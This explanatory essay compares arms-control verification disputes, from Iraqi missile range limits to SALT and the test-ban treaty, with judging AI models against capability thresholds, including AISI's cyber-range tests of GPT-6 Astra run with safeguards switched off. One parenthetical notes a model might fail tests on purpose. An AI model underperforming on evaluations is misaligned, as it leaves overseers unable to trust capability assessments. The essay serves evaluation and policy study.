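The UN's monitoring plan made the cap stricter by applying it to any delivery system that could exceed 150 kilometers "regardless of payload", so Iraq couldn't make a missile legal by promising to put a heavy warhead on it. For the imaginary missile, the range that counts is the one in the bottom row of the table, which is more than double the advertised range.

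UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) describes why inspectors still found it difficult to work out what a missile could do. Flight tests or technical documents are enough to judge a finished missile with a known warhead, especially one that far exceeds the limit, as the Scud did. But engineers can change the fuel load, payload and burn time of an unfinished missile after inspectors have watched it fly. A test flight therefore proves that a missile can fly at least that far, but not that it can't fly farther, much as a low score on an AI test may only reflect the test's conditions.

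Iraq had already built one missile, the J-1, that stayed within the range limit in its declared tests. Iraq hid the project inside its work on a permitted missile, the Ababil-100. Engineers flew the J-1 six times in early 1993, and Iraq later said the longest flight was 134 kilometers. UNSCOM could not confirm that distance, but in a report that Cordesman quotes, it judged that the missile, as tested, was "inherently capable of reaching proscribed ranges".

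UNSCOM responded by adding limits on hardware, which inspectors could check more easily. In 1994 it set a 600-millimeter limit on the diameter of the liquid-fueled missile Iraq was developing. This also limited the fuel, because for a given length the volume of fuel grows with the square of the diameter. UNSCOM also forbade Iraq to convert its SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles for use against ground targets, and in 1997 it banned the use of any SA-2 parts in ground-attack missiles. Iraq never formally accepted these rules, but it built no missiles that violated them until the inspectors left in December 1998.

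### The Al Samoud 2

Iraq started developing the Al Samoud 2 in 2001, when no inspectors were in the country. Its airframe was 760 millimeters across, up from 500 in the previous version, which gave it room for about 2.3 times as much fuel in the same length. It used engines from SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles. Iraq took some from its own missiles and imported around 380 more outside the UN's system for approving such purchases, according to UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003).

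The inspectors returned in November 2002, and Iraq gave them the test results in its declaration that December. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told diplomats that the missile had exceeded 150 kilometers in 13 of 40 tests, according to *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*, a news report from February 2003. A working document by UNMOVIC (2003) gives the longest flight as 183 kilometers, 22% over the limit.

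Iraqi officials told Blix that the finished missile would stay under 150 kilometers. According to Dawn's *Iraq may lose Al Samoud II* (2003), they argued that the missiles that flew over the limit had carried no warheads or guidance systems, so they were lighter than they would be in service. A lighter missile does fly farther, but the monitoring plan applied the limit regardless of payload.

UNMOVIC also had outside experts assess the missile's range. On February 10 and 11, 2003, it convened missile experts from China, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Ukraine and the United States; the Russian expert couldn't attend. They calculated the range from data Iraq had supplied and agreed unanimously that both declared versions could exceed 150 kilometers. The working document says this was true of the missile "as deployed", which answers Iraq's defense even if only the service version should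 count. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2003) announced the finding but gave no calculated range, so readers couldn't tell how far over the limit the service version was.

The experts did not decide whether a second missile, the solid-fueled Al Fatah, was legal. Iraq had designed it to fly 145 kilometers, but in one test it flew 161. The panel asked for more data, although a literal reading of "regardless of payload" would seem to ban any missile that had flown that far. UNMOVIC thought missiles near the limit required expert judgment because weather and test conditions can affect a single flight. It had still not decided when its inspectors left Iraq, and the Iraq Survey Group judged the missile illegal in 2004.

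Cordesman argued that the extra 33 kilometers mattered because Iraq could trade the additional range for a warhead about 50% heavier. Iraq could also lengthen the missile to hold more fuel, or add a second stage. UNMOVIC looked for projects to extend the range further, such as by clustering engines, but found no direct evidence of any.

On February 21, Blix ordered the missiles destroyed, and the work began on March 1. By the time the inspectors withdrew later that month, they had supervised the destruction of 72 of the 97 missiles Iraq had declared. Iraq fired about five of the others at the invading forces before recalling the system because of failures.

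Iraq violated the letter of the rule as well as its purpose. Its missile exceeded the range limit, and its engine imports violated the arms embargo. The inspectors could establish this because they had access to the missiles and Iraq's test data.

### Two definitions in the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under the treaty, but they could still put missiles of the same range on ships, submarines and aircraft.

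Article VII of the treaty defined the range of a new type of ballistic missile as the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it. For a new type of cruise missile, which flies under power like a small aircraft, range was the greatest distance it could cover in its standard design mode before running out of fuel.

The definition for ballistic missiles is practical because another country can track a test with its own radars and satellites, without knowing what is inside the missile. But the owner decides how far to fly it and with what load. A cruise missile can fly low, turn back on itself or come down with fuel left in its tank, so the distance it flies in a test is a less reliable guide to its range. The design-based definition prevents an owner from using short tests to hide a cruise missile's long range, but the other side must then estimate the size of the fuel tank and how fast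 the engine burns fuel, which is much harder from a distance.

### The 9M729

The treaty made an exception for naval and air-launched missiles, which developers often test from land first. Developers could fly these missiles to any range from a fixed launcher at a test site if the launcher was used only for testing and looked different from launchers for ground-based missiles. The Diplomat's *Revealed US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) explains that the exception covered missiles for submarines and ships.

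American officials believed that Russia had used this exception to develop a banned ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. Coats described the tests in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a statement to reporters in late 2018. Russia first flew the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometers, then flew the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range below 500 kilometers. To an outside observer, the first test could pass for work on a naval missile and the second for work on a permitted short-range one. Together, the tests showed Russian engineers that the missile could fly a banned distance and that it worked from a truck. Coats added that Russia was developing permitted cruise missiles at the same site and probably expected them to provide cover, as the Ababil-100 had for Iraq's J-1.

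Each kind of test was legal only under an assumption that the other contradicted. The long flights were legal only if Russia didn't intend to base the missile on land, and the flights from the mobile launcher were legal only if the missile's range was below 500 kilometers. Keeping the mobile flights short made no legal difference, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as how far it could fly before running out of fuel. If the American account is right, Russia broke the treaty's rules as well as defeating their purpose, and splitting the tests only made the violation harder to detect.

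Russia denied the charge. According to Coats, Russian officials did not acknowledge that the missile existed until the United States published its designation, 9M729, in late 2017. In November 2018, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia had tested the missile and that the missile complied fully with the treaty. He also accused the United States of inventing the charge to learn about Russian technology, as The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018) reported. In January 2019, the Russian defense ministry said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometers, ten less than an older model's, because its warhead was heavier.

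A heavier warhead shortens a missile's range, so the ministry's explanation is possible in principle, but it doesn't account for the long flights from the fixed launcher, which Coats said Russia had refused to discuss. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that the United States had given Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of companies involved. But the United States didn't publish the flight data, so outsiders had to trust a government that was preparing to leave the treaty. The treaty's dispute commission had met in November 2016 without making progress, and the United States withdrew in August 2019.

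### The RS-26

Tests of the RS-26, a Russian ballistic missile, were suspected of making its range look longer than it would be in service. In May 2012, Russia flew one about 5,800 kilometers, from Plesetsk in the northwest to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. In later tests, it flew the missile only about 2,000 kilometers. Under the INF Treaty, a missile's range was the longest distance it had flown in a test, so the 2012 flight put the RS-26 just above the treaty's 5,500-kilometer upper limit. It therefore counted as an intercontinental missile, which the treaty didn't ban.

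Critics suspected that the missile had carried a light payload on its long flight and that its range with a normal payload would fall within the banned band. The treaty's definition of ballistic range did not specify a payload, so even if they were right, Russia had broken no rule. The American government accepted the RS-26's classification as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). When it accused Russia over the 9M729, it called the RS-26 an ICBM and described the 9M729 as "distinct from" it.

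It is harder to say whether Russia defeated the treaty's purpose. A country can fire any intercontinental missile at a closer target, and the treaty's negotiators had chosen not to restrict such missiles. The RS-26 would also have counted toward the New START treaty's separate limits on long-range weapons. But a missile that can barely reach intercontinental range, and that Russia tested mostly at 2,000 kilometers, looks better suited to targets in Europe than in North America. In November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile called Oreshnik at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and the Pentagon said its design was based on the RS-26. That fits the critics' suspicion, though the INF Treaty had ended five years earlier, so Russia was by then free to adapt the design.

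## How were treaty definitions stretched?

The critics of the RS-26 believed that Russia had followed the wording of a treaty in order to defeat its purpose. People call this cheating, but they use the same word when a government declares a false figure, builds something the drafters forgot to cover, or sincerely disagrees about what the words mean or what the instruments show. The remedy for a false figure is inspection, and the remedy for a gap is redrafting, but a sincere disagreement may need only a better definition or better data. All three problems arose under the naval and nuclear treaties of the last century, sometimes over the same ship.

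### Ships weighed without their fuel

The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It limited cruisers to 10,000 long tons (about 10,160 metric tons) and their guns to 8 inches. A large warship can weigh thousands of tons more with full fuel tanks than with empty ones, and navies needed different amounts of fuel. An American cruiser had to be able to cross the Pacific, while an Italian one seldom had to leave the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted toward the limit, American designers would have had to give up armor or guns to carry the extra fuel.

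The negotiators settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition, food and stores, but "without fuel or reserve boiler feed water on board". Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, calls this a useful compromise, although no ship was ever in that condition. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 kept the definition for surface ships. For submarines, it also left out lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

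The compromise made the limit hard to check from outside. A cruiser 200 meters long and 18 meters wide sinks about one meter deeper for every 2,500 tons added. A foreign naval attaché who saw one floating a meter too low couldn't tell whether it was over the limit or had just refueled.

Several navies exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. Italy's four Zara-class cruisers displaced roughly 11,300 to 11,700 tons, or 13% to 17% too much, and Japan's Myoko class displaced about 11,000. Both governments declared 10,000. Some of the excess was probably accidental, since ships often end up heavier than their designers calculate. But a navy knows what its finished ships weigh, so the declared figures were knowingly false.

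### The Mogami class

The London treaty also split cruisers into two classes at a gun caliber of 6.1 inches (155 millimeters) and gave each navy a total tonnage for each class. Japan had already used up its allowance for the class with bigger guns. In the other class, Japan could build 50,955 tons of new cruisers by the end of 1936, according to Navypedia, a reference site on warships. The naval staff decided the best use of this tonnage was four ships of 8,500 tons followed by two of 8,450, for a total of 50,900.

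The first four became the Mogami class. Their designers adapted plans for an improved heavy cruiser that Japan had given up because of the treaty, and fitted fifteen 155-millimeter guns in five triple turrets. This was too much for an 8,500-ton hull. The early ships were weak and unstable, and strengthening them raised their displacement to about 11,000 tons. At that weight, four ships would use 44,000 tons of the allowance, leaving no room for a fifth. By declaring 8,500 tons for each ship, Japan made room on paper for two more. Naval Gazing describes the class as probably the worst violator of the tonnage limit.

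Japan designed the ships so that each triple turret could later be replaced by a twin turret with 8-inch guns. It made the change in 1939 and 1940, and NavWeaps lists the class among those rearmed with the larger gun. The treaties had expired by then, so the new guns broke no rule. While the limit was in force, an inspector measuring the guns would have found them to be exactly the permitted caliber. Inspectors could, however, have detected the false tonnage by weighing the ship, or at least by measuring its draft and checking its tanks.

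### The SS-19 and the word "heavy"

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement on offensive nuclear missiles in May 1972, as part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The text, reprinted in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*, barred both countries from converting launchers for "light" intercontinental missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but did not define either word.

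The American negotiators tried to define a heavy missile as any with a volume above 70 cubic meters, about the size of the SS-11, then the largest light missile on either side. Sidney Graybeal, who later represented the United States on the joint commission that handled compliance questions, explained why the Soviets refused in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He said they "knew full well" how large their next missile, the SS-19, would be, and would not agree to a number that outlawed it. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation read out a unilateral statement that the United States would consider any missile heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest existing light missile.

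The SS-19 had a volume of about 100 cubic meters, 45% more than the SS-11's 69, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978). But the State Department told Congress in 1979 that the missile's size was not a violation, because only the American statement ruled it out and the Soviets had made clear that they disagreed with it.

The two sides had agreed not to "significantly" increase the dimensions of their silos, and they took "significantly" to mean by more than 10 to 15 percent. They didn't specify which dimensions, or whether depth and diameter could both grow at once. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is proportional to its depth and to the square of its diameter.

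| Change to the silo | Increase in volume |
|---|---|
| 15% deeper | 15% |
| 10% wider | 21% |
| 15% wider | 32% |
| 10% deeper and wider | 33% |
| 15% deeper and wider | 52% |

Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, insisted that the background to the talks allowed 15% growth in only one dimension. Colin Gray, a defense analyst, pointed out that the dispute might hardly matter. Some newer missiles used a "cold launch", in which compressed gas pushes the missile out before its engine lights. A wider missile can then fit in the same silo, because the silo needs no spare room for exhaust. The SS-19 didn't use this technique, yet American intelligence found no silos enlarged beyond the agreed limit.

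The SALT II treaty of 1979, formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, closed the gap in the silo rule by capping the increase in internal volume at 32%. Each side could choose how to divide the increase between depth and diameter. The figure matches the third row of the table, so the negotiators seem to have adopted the most generous version of Nitze's reading.

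The silo rule of 1972 did prevent the Soviets from putting SS-9s into SS-11 silos. The SS-9 was a much larger missile and the Americans' main worry at the time. The rule didn't solve the problem of the SS-19, but Graybeal told the senators that "no one should have dreamed that it solved it".

### Statements that bind nobody

Several senators had thought that the American statement about heavy missiles had some force. Graybeal told them that such statements did not bind the Soviets, and that "silence does not mean agreement", since a government that says nothing remains free to decide later. Another American statement even helped the Soviets. A companion treaty forbade testing air-defense radars against ballistic missiles, but the United States had announced that it would not object to radars used for safety or measurement at a test range. When the United States later complained about a radar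 for the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system, the Soviets replied that range instrumentation was allowed.

John Glenn, the senator and former astronaut, feared that SALT II would repeat the mistake. The two sides had finally agreed to set the boundary between light and heavy missiles at the launch-weight and throw-weight of the Soviet SS-19. Throw-weight is the weight a missile can send toward its targets, including the warheads and the equipment that aims and releases them. The United States announced that it would treat the boundary as 90,000 kilograms of launch-weight and 3,600 kilograms of throw-weight. A CIA official corrected Glenn on one point, explaining that the United States was applying these numbers to its own next missile, not presenting them as the SS-19's true figures. The limit still depended on the SS-19's actual weights, which only the Soviet Union had measured.

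### Five percent of what?

SALT II allowed each country to test and deploy one "new type" of light intercontinental missile. The negotiators therefore needed to distinguish a new missile from an improved old one. They defined a missile as new if it differed from every existing type in its number of stages or kind of propellant, or by more than 5% in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight.

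The negotiators chose 5% partly because nobody could reliably detect smaller changes from a distance, according to a March 1984 review by the Federation of American Scientists. The Carter administration first sought a ban on nearly all modifications, but the Pentagon and the Soviets objected because both had improvements of their own in mind. After the two sides agreed on 5%, the Soviet delegation suddenly proposed applying the limit only to growth, so that a smaller missile would never count as new. American analysts suspected that the Soviets were looking for a loophole.

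In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a missile with ten warheads, the SS-24, and declared it as its one new type. The following February it tested the SS-25, which carried one warhead and could be moved by truck. Moscow said the SS-25 was a modernized SS-13, a missile from the 1960s of which it had deployed only 60. Both had three stages and solid fuel, so whether the SS-25 counted as a new type depended on how much it differed in size and weight.

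The American government said the SS-25's throw-weight was 50% greater than the SS-13's. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's, as the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) reported. The Soviet Union wouldn't publish either figure.

American analysts were in a weak position to answer because they had never obtained complete data on the SS-13's launch-weight or throw-weight. The Soviets had tested it when American surveillance was poorer. Suppose analysts could measure the new missile perfectly but knew the old one's throw-weight only to within 10%. If their estimate for the old missile was 100, the true value could be anywhere from 90 to 110. If it was 90, the treaty would allow the modernized missile a throw-weight between 85.5 and 94.5. If it was 110, the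 legal range would be 104.5 to 115.5.

These two ranges don't overlap, so the analysts could not certify that the new missile was legal, whatever its throw-weight, even if it was. They could be sure of a violation only if its throw-weight was below 85.5 or above 115.5. This problem arises whenever the uncertainty about the baseline exceeds the permitted change. More data on the new missile can't fix it, and the old missile's tests were long over.

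A large enough measured difference can still show a violation when the baseline is poorly known. The SS-25's throw-weight appeared to exceed the SS-13's by 50%. For the SS-25 to be legal, the SS-13's true throw-weight would have had to be about 20% more than the Americans thought, and the SS-25's about 16% less. Errors of 10% in each wouldn't have been enough. The federation nevertheless concluded in 1984 that nobody had shown a violation. The SS-25 had flown only four or five times, and administration officials conceded that they didn't know enough about the SS-13 to make a direct accusation. The federation favored arms control and thought the missile harmless, but its conclusion was reasonable given the evidence then available.

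American officials hardened their position faster than the public evidence strengthened. In February 1985, Reagan declared in his *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* that the Soviet Union had violated the rule. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the deployed missile "an unquestionable violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. In June 1985, the Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the charges as mythical and denied that a second new type existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. The following year, Reagan cited Soviet violations when he announced that the United States would exceed SALT II's numerical limits. By then, the United States was also developing a second new missile of its own but hadn't yet tested it.

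The data Moscow declared for the 1991 START treaty later supported the American side. They listed a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25, which is 67% more. START's own way of counting throw-weight may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. If so, the Soviet claim was a false declaration that looked like an honest disagreement for eight years, because only the Soviets could have settled it.

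An AI threshold written as an increase over a baseline, like OpenAI's High threshold in biology, has the same weakness. Somebody has to establish how well a novice would have done with the tools of 2021, which gets harder over time.

### What vague wording made possible

The Americans might have settled the SS-25 question by reading the missile's telemetry, the performance data it radioed to the ground during tests, but the Soviets had encrypted much of it. SALT II banned encryption only where it "impedes verification", and even the American negotiators conceded that this was a judgment call. This vague clause thus prevented the United States from enforcing a more precise one elsewhere in the treaty.

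The negotiators had reasons for the vagueness, however. *SALT Shakers*, an article from the period, points out that both countries wanted to keep some right to encrypt. American negotiators thought Moscow would never accept a total ban on encryption. *SALT Shakers* adds that a more specific rule would have required the United States to reveal what its intelligence services could intercept. Washington had been so nervous about this that for several years it ordered its negotiators not to mention telemetry at all. The Soviets later exploited the difficulty by offering to resolve the matter if the Americans would say which channels they needed.

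The same defense applies to the undefined "heavy" missile. In 1972 the alternative to a vague clause was probably no clause, or no agreement, since the Soviets would not give up the SS-19. The United States got a freeze on the number of launchers and kept SS-9s out of the smaller silos, but it shouldn't have believed that it had also got what it had failed to negotiate. When the Senate Intelligence Committee examined SALT II, it expected the Soviet Union to push any ambiguity in the treaty as far as it could, but it considered the joint commission a valuable place to resolve the resulting disputes.

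This defense is weaker when a definition is vague because nobody thought about it, or because one party wrote it alone. A developer that drafts its own safety framework doesn't need an opponent's signature.

### How much is zero?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 replaced the 150-kiloton limit with a ban on "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It sets no numerical yield limit and doesn't define a nuclear explosion. Hafemeister's *Progress in CTBT Monitoring Since its 1999 Senate Defeat* (2007) describes it as a ban on explosions "of any yield", which governments usually call the zero-yield standard.

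It is not obvious what counts as zero nuclear yield. In "subcritical" experiments, weapons laboratories use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Some atoms split anyway and release a little nuclear energy, but the United States considers these experiments legal. It considers "hydronuclear" tests illegal because the plutonium does sustain a chain reaction, though only briefly, and the nuclear energy released may equal no more than a few kilograms of TNT. During the negotiations, the nuclear powers had proposed allowances ranging from about two kilograms to hundreds of tons, until the United States and France endorsed zero in August 1995.

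The State Department later said that the negotiators had deliberately left out a definition because a technical list of permitted experiments would have created loopholes. It would also have reopened the argument over allowances. As a result, the standard appears nowhere in the treaty's text, and compliance with it can't be checked with distant instruments. Hafemeister reports that a completed monitoring network should identify explosions of about 100 tons in hard rock across most of the northern hemisphere's land, and of 10 tons or less at Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site. Sensors next to a test site could detect explosions of 10 kilograms, and sensors two meters from an experiment could detect less than a gram, but the host government would have to allow them on site.

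American accusations have mostly concerned tests with yields too low for the network to identify. In 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing its testing moratorium in a way consistent with zero yield. The State Department went further in 2020 and raised concerns about China too. Both countries denied the accusations. Differing interpretations of the treaty could in principle explain the charge against Russia, but Russian officials had told their parliament in 2000 that hydronuclear tests would contradict the treaty. If they meant it, the American and Russian governments agree on what counts as a banned test but disagree about whether Russia conducted one.

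In October 2025 Donald Trump announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The word "testing" was ambiguous, and a few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the plans involved "noncritical explosions", which test a weapon's other parts without a nuclear explosion.

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on June 22, 2020, and of preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. China denied this as well. The organization that runs the treaty's monitoring network first replied that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged explosion. American officials then cited a magnitude of 2.75 recorded at a station in Kazakhstan. That corresponds to about 20 tons under the conversion in Hafemeister, which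 is for a bomb packed tightly into hard rock. The kind of ground can change the figure tenfold in either direction, and a bomb in a large cavity would produce an even weaker signal.

The monitoring organization confirmed that the station had recorded two very small events, twelve seconds apart. It said both were far below the roughly 500 tons at which its network can identify a nuclear explosion, and that the data alone couldn't establish their cause. On-site inspections might, but the treaty provides for them only once it enters into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

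## How is an AI model measured against a threshold?

Testers can see an AI model's abilities only by giving it tasks, so their judgment of whether it has crossed a threshold depends on which tasks they choose and how much time and help they give it. Seismometers within range, by contrast, detect an underground nuclear explosion whether or not the country that set it off cooperates.

### From wording to verdict

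OpenAI went through the usual steps before it decided in September 2026 that Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking. The first is a threat model, an account of who could do harm and how. The Critical definition implies an attacker who supplies little more than a goal, while Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by the amount of expected harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could therefore reach High, OpenAI's lower cyber level, without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

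OpenAI couldn't test Astra on a working power grid, so it relied on proxies. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench but only 39% on the version rebuilt from recent flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. Either the newer flaws were harder, or Astra had seen answers to the older ones in its training data. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes another set of tests, which a security firm ran with OpenAI on real systems. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15%).

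The Critical definition has no pass mark, so somebody had to judge whether solving 38% of Irregular's challenges amounts to breaking into "many" hardened systems. In August, OpenAI wrote that its test results, "in addition to expert assessments", meant it could not rule out Critical ability. Senior management had the final say. Other companies are often vaguer about this last step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' policies and found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

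When a model does so well on the tests that they can no longer distinguish it from a better one, the assessment depends almost entirely on judgment. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had reached this point by February 2026, when the company reported on the risk that its models could automate research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and that the risk of it automating any kind of research was therefore very low. Anthropic's staff know that job better than any benchmark designer, but 16 people is a small sample, and they work for the company that a different answer would hurt.

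### An outside test of Astra

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results that bear on OpenAI's verdict. It had tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, known as cyber ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for the model to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Each model started on a machine with standard hacking software and a network connection, but no login details. It had to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the part of the network that held the company's research.

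| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, which reports that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The test is a good fit for one half of the Critical definition, carrying out a novel attack from a one-line goal. The models received only the objective, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools.

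Zero Energy is a poorer fit for "real-world critical systems". It is small and has no real users, and several conditions favored the attacker, as Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but nobody was defending it. Its security patches dated from before September 2026, and AISI had disabled one of Windows' defenses for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also unintentionally let the models reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing ones.

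Even so, the change has been fast. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. About seven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra solved a much harder range every time. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

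On Zero Energy, the score went from zero to 100% between one OpenAI model and the next, so a developer that planned to add safeguards at 50% would have had no warning at 20%. Stelling and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a safety margin because dangerous abilities can arrive unexpectedly. A lower pass mark on Zero Energy wouldn't have provided that margin, but an easier test would have, and results on one such test, The Last Ones, had provided a warning in April.

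### Tools, time and attempts

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, at least half of the successes would have counted as failures, unless the model had managed with fewer tokens. On The Last Ones, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off, according to Anterola and colleagues. A failure under such a limit shows only that the model couldn't do the task with that many tokens, and an attacker may be able to pay for more.

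AISI noted that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human steering it could all have improved the results. Safeguards matter as well. A model that refuses to attack a network gets the same score as one that doesn't know how, which is why AISI switched the safeguards off. (A model might also fail on purpose, which is a separate problem.)

Testers must also decide whether to count the average attempt or the best one. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts. An attacker who can try ten times has a 40% chance of at least one success, and one who can try a hundred times has a 99% chance. The average success rate is the better guide if a failed attack alerts the defenders and prevents another try. The chance of at least one success matters more if the attacker can try a hundred different companies. OpenAI's Critical definition mentions tools, but it doesn't specify a budget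 or a number of attempts.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards if a model succeeds in more than half of its runs at some task, and the model's true success rate is 60%. The developer should add the safeguards, but in a short test the model may well succeed in half of its runs or fewer.

| Number of runs | Chance that the model scores 50% or less |
|---|---|
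| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 24% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

A 50% line therefore means little unless the developer also fixes the number of runs. The exact wording matters too. If the promise had been worded "half or more" instead of "more than half", a score of 5 out of 10 would have crossed the line, and the chance of missing this model in ten runs would have fallen from 37% to 17%.

AISI's tests on The Last Ones mostly used ten runs. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. Chance could also have produced that increase, though the newer version may well have been better. If the nine successes were split at random between two batches of ten runs, the second batch would get six or more about 18% of the time. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's system card gives 2 successes out of 10, while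 AISI reported 3. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a score of 2 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

Scores of zero are easy to misread. Anterola and colleagues list a success rate below 5% for two models that failed all ten attempts. Ten failures are too few to establish that, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten about 35% of the time.

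More runs would reduce random error, and they are affordable for automated tests. A hundred runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6 Astra's median cost would come to about $43,000. Trials with human volunteers are far harder to repeat. More runs would not correct an error that affects every run in the same way. If the token limit is too low, every run will underestimate the model's capability, just as the Nevada formula overestimated the yield of every Soviet test in Kazakhstan.

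### "Cannot rule out"

When a model is tested in ten runs against a 50% threshold, most scores are inconclusive. At 95% confidence, a score of 0 or 1 shows that the model's true success rate is below the threshold, and a score of 9 or 10 shows that it is above. A model on either side of the threshold could score anything from 2 to 8. With a hundred runs, the inconclusive scores are 42 to 58.

The developer's response to an inconclusive score can matter more than the score itself. If the developer adds safeguards only when ten runs show that a model has crossed the threshold, the model with the 60% success rate will get them about 5% of the time. If the developer adds them unless the runs rule out a crossing, that model will get them more than 99% of the time. But the second policy also causes many false alarms, since a model with a true rate of 30%, well below the threshold, would get the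 safeguards about 85% of the time.

In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out from its tests that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for helping people make known biological or chemical weapons. It provisionally treated the threshold as crossed and switched on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of security measures and filters. Later that year, OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 had reached its High level in biology, but treated the model as High. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

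This reasoning works for a trigger because uncertainty about a model's capabilities can be a good reason for a developer to take precautions. An accusation needs stronger evidence, and uncertainty about the yields of Soviet nuclear tests was poor evidence of cheating.

However, this practice means that the safeguards don't depend on the formal finding. Anthropic concluded that its later model Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, but it added protections against that risk too. The website gentic.news argues that the difficulty of measuring such abilities biases formal findings toward "not crossed", and suggests adding intermediate warning levels. The bias does less harm as long as the developer adds the safeguards anyway. But a developer that has never declared that its model crossed the threshold can probably drop those safeguards later without appearing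 to break a promise.

Precautionary safeguards also have to be switched on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had been off for 133 million chats with contractors during the eleven months after it first deployed the filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### One scale for every company

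Companies define their thresholds differently and often use private tests, so an outsider can't easily compare one company's verdict with another's. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to put the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on a common scale. For hacking and biological weapons, they chose expected harm per year. For each kind of attack:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

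They estimate how much AI adds to this figure for each kind of attack and total the increases. They then adjust for who can use the model. Making the weights downloadable doubles the estimated harm compared with public access, while restricting the model to vetted customers removes almost all of it.

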